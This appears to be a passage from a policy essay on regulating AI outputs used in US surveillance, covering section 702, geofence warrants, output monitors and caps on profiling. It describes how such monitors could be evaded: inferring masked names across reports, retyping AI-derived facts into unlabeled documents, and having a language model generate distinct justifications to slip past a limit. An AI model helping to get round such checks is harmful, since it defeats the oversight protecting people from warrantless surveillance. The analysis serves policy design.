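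There is a good technical reason to regulate outputs here instead of searches. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains that the current rules for section 702 data apply when an analyst searches for a name, email address or other identifier belonging to an American. A language model can search by meaning. If an analyst asks who is organizing a protest, it can find an American whose messages never use the word "protest", without anyone entering that person's name. A monitor that checked search terms would miss this, but one that checked outputs would stop the answer when the name appeared.

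Outputs can still identify people indirectly. Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a code such as "USP1", and a reader who wants the name has to make a formal, recorded request. Just Security warns that a model could work out the name from several reports without a request. The formula would forbid the model to reveal it only if the checker recognized a description such as "the mayor's brother" as an output about someone.

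Congress let section 702 lapse in June 2026, but existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose renewing section 702 without major reforms and have long sought a warrant requirement. Depending on its wording, that requirement could write part of the formula into law.

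### What people still have to decide

Someone has to decide whether an output is about a person. Software can match names and phone numbers, and a classifier can flag likely descriptions of people, but both will miss some outputs about people and flag some harmless ones. After an agent has read the broker's file, everything it writes gets the bulk-data label, so even an email that greets a colleague by name would need a court order or an exception.

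Someone also has to decide whether the grounds are real. Labels can show that a witness statement did not come from the AI, provided nobody has tampered with it. An officer could read event 4 on a screen and type "an informant told me that Bob travels with Ann" into a new document. The document would have no bulk-data label, so someone would have to ask to speak to the informant to discover the lie.

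The formula leaves open whether the judge should have signed. For a search warrant, the usual test is probable cause, which the Supreme Court, quoting an earlier case, called "not readily, or even usefully, reduced to a neat set of legal rules". Standard 2 also requires the analysis to be proportionate to the security interest it serves. The formula records that a judge made a decision and which judge it was, but its result is the same whether or not the judge was careful.

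### Useful work that the rule would block

The rule would stop some investigations that start without a suspect. In the *Chatrie* case, police knew where and when someone had robbed a bank, but not who did it. Their warrant specified a place and a time but named nobody, so under the rule an AI system could not have told them about any phone near the bank. Google received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, though the Supreme Court noted some uncertainty about how often they work. The Court left open whether the *Chatrie* warrant was specific enough to be valid.

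Drafters could allow court orders that specify a place and a time if the system identifies phones by code number. But in *Chatrie*, the coded data that police received at the second step showed trips to private homes, a school and a hospital. Anyone who knew the neighbourhood could probably have identified the owners of some of those phones. Just Security also cites studies in which language models matched pseudonymous accounts to people's LinkedIn profiles.

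This objection is hard to answer with better wording, because the search for the robber and the search of the Tulsa mosque have nearly the same form. Both start with a place and return the people who were there. They differ in the reason for the search, which a judge can assess but a monitor cannot. An exception for court orders that name a place, limited to listed crimes and small areas, would therefore be reasonable. The ban's protection would then depend more on the judge and less on the formula.

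Other useful work is easier to accommodate. Standard 2 has no emergency exception for people in the United States, while *Chatrie* did not cast doubt on warrantless emergency searches. The drafters could let a supervisor declare an emergency for a named person, such as a lost hiker, and have the monitor block further outputs after 24 hours unless a court order has arrived. A payroll office that wants a list of soldiers the Army paid twice needs the exemption for open, non-intelligence analysis. The formula could include this exemption as a public register of approved programmes, although someone would have to check that each programme did only its declared work.

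### Mass profiling under individual orders

The opposite objection is that an agency could profile a whole city by getting a separate court order for each resident, and the formula would permit every one of those profiles. According to Just Security, the US Army used about 1,500 agents during the Vietnam War and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. A judge who spent ten minutes on each order and worked eight hours a day would need more than eight years to review 100,000 orders. The eleven judges of the foreign intelligence surveillance court could finish in about nine months if they did nothing else. Requiring individual orders therefore slows mass profiling considerably, but only if judges read each one.

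Standard 2 forbids authorizations that apply to a whole category of people, and 100,000 orders with the same grounds would be one in disguise. A checker can look for this by limiting how many people a single piece of evidence may implicate:

for every ground g: #{ p : some order w names p and relies on g } ≤ 10.

The limit would block orders against everyone who appears in one crowd photograph. It would also block orders against the 11th member of a real conspiracy that a single informant had exposed, so a judge would need the power to lift it.

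An agency could get around this limit on shared grounds by having a language model write a different justification for each person. The limit would not catch 100,000 justifications that each cited a different trivial fact. Just Security describes a similar risk with the rules on keeping intercepted messages, where a model could weaken the official sign-off by producing justifications faster than any human workforce.

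The cap on people profiled is harder to evade because it does not depend on the grounds for profiling them. If the drafters cap profiling at 1,000 people in any 30 days, counted across all agencies and suppliers together, profiling 100,000 people would take more than eight years, however quickly the judges signed.
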